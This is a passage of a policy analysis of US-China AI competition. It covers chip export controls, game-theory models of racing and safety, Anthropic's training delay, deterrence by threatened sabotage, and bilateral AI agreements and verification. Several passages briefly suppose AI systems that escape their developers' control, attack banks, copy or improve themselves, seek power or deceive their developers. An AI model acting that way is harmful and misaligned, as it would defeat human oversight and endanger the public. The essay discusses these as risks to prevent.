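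Selling wouldn't necessarily prevent it, though. Beijing can create demand for Huawei's chips through government purchasing and restrictions on foreign chips, and it already did so while American chips were available. IFP also cites a forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many AI processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. If that forecast was right, output was growing quickly in the year Washington reopened H200 sales. But since few H200s arrived, this doesn't show how Huawei would cope with large American sales.

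So far, the controls together have probably made customers keener to buy from Huawei but left it with far fewer chips to sell. Huawei doesn't plan to make a chip that matches the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Grunewald expects Chinese production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, expands its output of high-bandwidth memory, while Epoch AI thinks memory could hold Huawei back through 2028. If Grunewald is right, Huawei could start to benefit from the customers and software it gained because of the controls.

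### What a race, a marathon and two lasting powers imply for chip sales

If the competition is a race with a finish line a few years away, withholding chips is the better choice. Huawei's position in the 2030s would hardly matter, and neither would a few billion dollars of lost sales. In the earlier model of self-accelerating growth, lengthening China's lag from six months to nine raises the leader's advantage from 3 times to 4 times three months before the end, but only from 1.25 times to about 1.4 times two years before the end. But if the race is for market share, as Sacks described it, selling is the way to win, so the two sides of the dispute have different contests in mind.

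The choice is less clear if the competition is a marathon decided by adoption. The H200 is good at running models, so selling it could help China use AI more widely. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers because it lacked compute, which suggests that more chips would bring more use. But over 20 years China will very likely learn to make good AI chips anyway, so the delay from withholding them matters less as time passes. Withholding chips also does nothing to help American companies use AI. A government that believed in the marathon would probably restrict fewer chips and worry more about adoption at home.

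Kahl thinks the H200 decision made a lasting two-power structure more likely. If the two countries will coexist as AI powers for decades, regular sales of older chips have some appeal because they keep part of China's industry dependent on American suppliers while leaving the United States with the newest chips. But this leverage depends on Chinese companies expecting the sales to continue. After the changes of the past year, a company planning a data centre for 2028 has good reason to order from Huawei.

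## Speed, safety and agreements between rivals

Chip controls are meant to slow a rival down, but each country also has to decide how fast to go itself and whether to offer the other a deal. If the competition is a marathon, it seems to call for steady investment, and if it is a lasting two-power order, for rules of coexistence. The case for speed in a race is weaker than it looks, because a country that rushes may build an AI system that harms both countries, such as one that nobody can control or one that helps terrorists make a biological weapon.

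### When does rushing pay?

Suppose the United States and China can each develop AI carefully or rush. Leading is worth 10 points to a country, coming second is worth 4, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of leading, so each can expect 7 points. If only one rushes, it leads unless there is a disaster. If both rush, their chances of leading are even again, but a disaster is more likely than if only one does.

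In the table's lower-danger case, the chance of disaster is 20% if one country rushes and 40% if both do. In the higher-danger case, those chances are 40% and 60%. Each pair of payoffs lists the American payoff first.

| United States | China | Lower danger | Higher danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Rushes | Careful | 8, 3.2 | 6, 2.4 |
| Careful | Rushes | 3.2, 8 | 2.4, 6 |
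| Rushes | Rushes | 4.2, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.8 |

With the lower danger, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get a payoff of 4.2 each, although each would get 7 if neither rushed. Promises can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each country would gain by breaking its word, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties.

With the higher danger, a country still does better to rush if its rival rushes, but it does better to be careful if its rival is careful. The race becomes this kind of game, called a coordination game, when the danger from a single country rushing passes 30%. Neither country wants to cheat, so each only needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back. Talks might provide that reason, so a more dangerous race can be easier to stop by agreement.

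If there is a finish line and coming second is worth nothing, two careful countries can expect 5 points each, and a country gains by rushing against a careful rival as long as the danger is below 50%. Belief in a race does make speed more tempting. But at the lower level of danger, two rushing countries would get only 3 points each, so they would still gain from an agreement they could enforce.

In a marathon, coming second might be worth 8 points. Rushing against a careful rival would then make sense only if the danger is below 10%, so steady investment is the better choice for anyone who thinks the danger is higher.

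In a lasting two-power order, the two countries play this game repeatedly. Suppose that once one of them rushes, neither is ever careful again. With the lower danger, a country that rushes gains one extra point now but loses 2.8 points in every later round, so rushing is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below about 26%. Coexistence therefore makes restraint more attractive if each country can tell when the other has cheated, but it doesn't guarantee restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to coexist for decades and still had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them by the mid-1980s.

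All these payoffs depend on what leaders believe. If one government thinks the risk is 10% and the other thinks it is 50%, the first will want to rush even if the second is careful. Evidence about accidents could then help them reach an agreement more than trade concessions would.

### Why more rivals and more information can make a race deadlier

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which teams can trade safety for speed. It works like this:

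1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with precautions.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s.
3. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0. The number e is "enmity". If it is 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

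If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team's precautions help only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so a team with many rivals has less reason to be careful.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its level of precautions at s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams. If the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer, and would want to.

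With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | e = 1, capabilities unknown | e = 1, capabilities known | e = 0.5, capabilities unknown | e = 0.5, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because the best two teams are usually close together and a leader who knows that takes few precautions. Adding rivals usually makes it more dangerous too. But if each team knows only its own capability and hardly minds losing (e = 0.1), a third team lowers the danger from about 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions without losing its lead.

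Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. When two teams know each other's capabilities, halving the enmity between them cuts the danger from 67% to 42%. If Washington and Beijing could convince each other that the winner would leave the loser alone, both would have less reason to cut corners, even without inspections. But that promise would be hard to believe from a country about to gain a decisive advantage.

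The formula s = Δ/e also supports chip controls on safety grounds, since a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. But an American company's nearest rivals are other American companies, so even a nine-month national lead over China would leave each of them little room for caution unless they slowed down together or the government made them do so.

The model has one winner and no way to make a deal, so it doesn't show that inspections would be harmful. A rival may rush if it learns how close the race is, but it may be less inclined to rush if it can see that the other side is keeping an agreement.

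### Would American restraint hand China the lead?

Many American politicians and companies argue that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban never became law.

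In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation a great deal, and that dropping them makes a country safer. If both countries drop their safeguards, he writes, neither gets a lasting lead and both become more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody controls.

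His evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The gap has widened since, but the lag is still only months. A lag that short also weakens the case for regulating in one country. If American rules stopped American models from helping with biological weapons, and Chinese companies published equally capable models without that restriction six months later, the rules would delay access to that help by six months. Some of the safeguards Abiri wants, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, would work whoever made the model, but others would need China to adopt them too.

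Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on the cost of regulation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is reassuring about rules that require paperwork and testing, but less so about a rule that forbids a company from training its next model.

A serious security argument supports the opposing view. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker discovers them. But this is a reason to give defenders early access to good models, which a company could do while still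 testing whether to release them to the public.

A country that slows down for safety loses its lead only if the delay is longer than the lead. With a lead of three to nine months, the United States would not fall behind because of a month of safety tests, but it could if it paused for a year.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model do what people intend). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new one for capabilities research.

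Anthropic's six-week training delay equals between about a seventh and nearly half of the American lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. On that estimate, it helped China very little and gave the world almost no extra time to prepare, since both effects depend on those few days. The benefit, if any, is six weeks of work on the safety of one company's model.

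The test is mild because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its decision didn't bind anyone else. If every large American developer stopped both research and training for six weeks, the United States could lose much closer to six weeks. Even so, the case disproves the idea that any restraint at all gives China the lead.

Some proposals go much further and call for a general slowdown. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading companies did. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Such a ban would need China's participation, so it would have to solve the prisoner's dilemma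 between the two countries.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that doesn't trust its rival to hold back could threaten to stop it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

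Under MAIM, a government that saw its rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the project before it could succeed. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, move on to attacks on power supplies or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A rival that expected this would not make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think data centres are vulnerable enough that MAIM already roughly describes the situation. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and consider inspections.

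The threat of sabotage can discourage rushing even if the rivals don't trust each other. In the lower-danger game, a country that rushes against a careful rival gets 8 points, compared with 7 if it is careful too. If successful sabotage would push it back into second place, worth 4 points, then rushing is worse on average than being careful when the chance of success is above one in four.

But the saboteur has to know what the other side is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist writing in AI Frontiers, calls this an "observability problem". Suppose an intelligence agency watches 50 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for superintelligence. If it has a 90% chance of spotting that one and wrongly flags 10% of the others, only about one warning in six is correct. Real agencies might do worse, because satellite images don't show better algorithms.

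It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about AI systems that carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that companies may approach this gradually, with AI doing more of the work each month while people remain formally in charge. Unlike a nuclear launch, the change from research assistant to independent researcher doesn't happen on a single day. Some vagueness can help deterrence, because a cautious leader will stay well below an unclear threshold, but it could also lead a nervous rival to attack a project that would never have crossed it.

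The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to escalation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on striking first. If Chinese hackers cut the power to an American data centre, Washington would have to guess whether more attacks would follow. If Washington retaliated, Beijing would have to make a similar guess. A threat that both governments believe might prevent a reckless project, but a mistaken attack could start a conflict that MAIM is meant to prevent.

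Sabotage may not work for long. A developer can keep copies of its model and training code in several places. Because one large site can be enough to train an advanced model, an attacker would have to disable many sites and keep them disabled. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more plausible as a way to delay one enormous project than as a permanent substitute for an agreement.

### What the two governments have agreed

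The US and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, as Bucknall and colleagues note, and officials held a separate dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. Three main results have followed.

| Date | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Whether AI may help with warnings, plans and targets |
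| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and what each side must disclose |
| November 2026 | By American accounts, "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | What either phrase means |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe their statement as also ruling out AI in nuclear command and control, but that goes beyond what the White House published. The difference matters because a president could keep the final decision and still make it in ten minutes on the basis of a false alarm from an AI warning system.

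In their September 2026 agreement, the US and China announced an incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House didn't define an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that it isn't clear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

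A hotline can be valuable even without precise rules. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese banks, an early call from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking the incident for a deliberate US attack. But a hotline does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wants to keep it that way. Stan reports that he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

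On 24 September, just before that agreement, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But according to China's official account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

Trump had changed his language by the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. BigGo Finance reported that he told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' approaches as opposed.

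Bessent described a more specific understanding on military AI, but gave two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation. Even the first version could mean very little in practice. American planners using AI selected targets in Iran at a rate of one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to check each one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

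The official Chinese account is more cautious than either American version. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries *should* strengthen coordination on AI safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account includes no agreed guardrails or promise about military AI. The two governments may well have reached an understanding that China chose not to publicise. But neither can easily accuse the other of breaking it until both describe it in the same terms.

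These agreements suit the coordination game better than the prisoner's dilemma. They may reassure two governments that already want to be careful, but they provide for no inspections or penalties against a government that doesn't.

### Chinese proposals and the problem of checking

Some Chinese scientists want much more definite limits. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in proposing red lines at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. The red lines would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving their developers. At a later meeting in Venice, the group proposed that each country set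 up an authority to detect and respond to AI emergencies. These authorities could serve as the contacts for an incident channel.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has suggested a different approach, the "AI-45° law". On a graph of capability against safety, progress should follow the diagonal, so that neither gets far ahead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, every precaution slows development. Zhou thinks research can improve both capability and safety, which would ease that trade-off. But a company would still have to decide what to do when capability gets ahead of safety.

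Chinese scientists do not set their country's policy, just as Hinton does not set America's, but Beijing does favour international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. This position partly serves its own interests, since the country that is behind loses less from a limit on frontier AI. Beijing would be less keen on a limit that froze both countries where they are, because that would preserve the American lead.

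Any limit on training would be hard to check from outside. The high estimate of chips smuggled into China exceeds the low one by enough to fill 16 data centres the size of Huawei's Horinger site. Inspectors would need to see inside data centres without learning how the models work.

Rivals have solved similar problems before. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tested methods for measuring each other's nuclear explosions. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph one another from the air, the observed country can inspect the aircraft and its cameras or supply its own aircraft. An AI agreement could similarly let the host country examine an inspector's equipment before the inspector brings it to a data centre.

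Bucknall and colleagues judge possible research projects by four risks:

- They could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere.
- They could help the rival more than one's own side.
- They could reveal secrets.
- They could give someone the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

Testing whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon is valuable safety work, but the tests can reveal sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols, like verification methods, may be more suitable for cooperation between rivals.

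Neither verification research nor an incident channel requires the two countries to exchange models or training methods. Verification research would take years to produce an inspection system that both trusted, but the incident channel could use a shared protocol now, starting with a list of which events each government must report and how soon.
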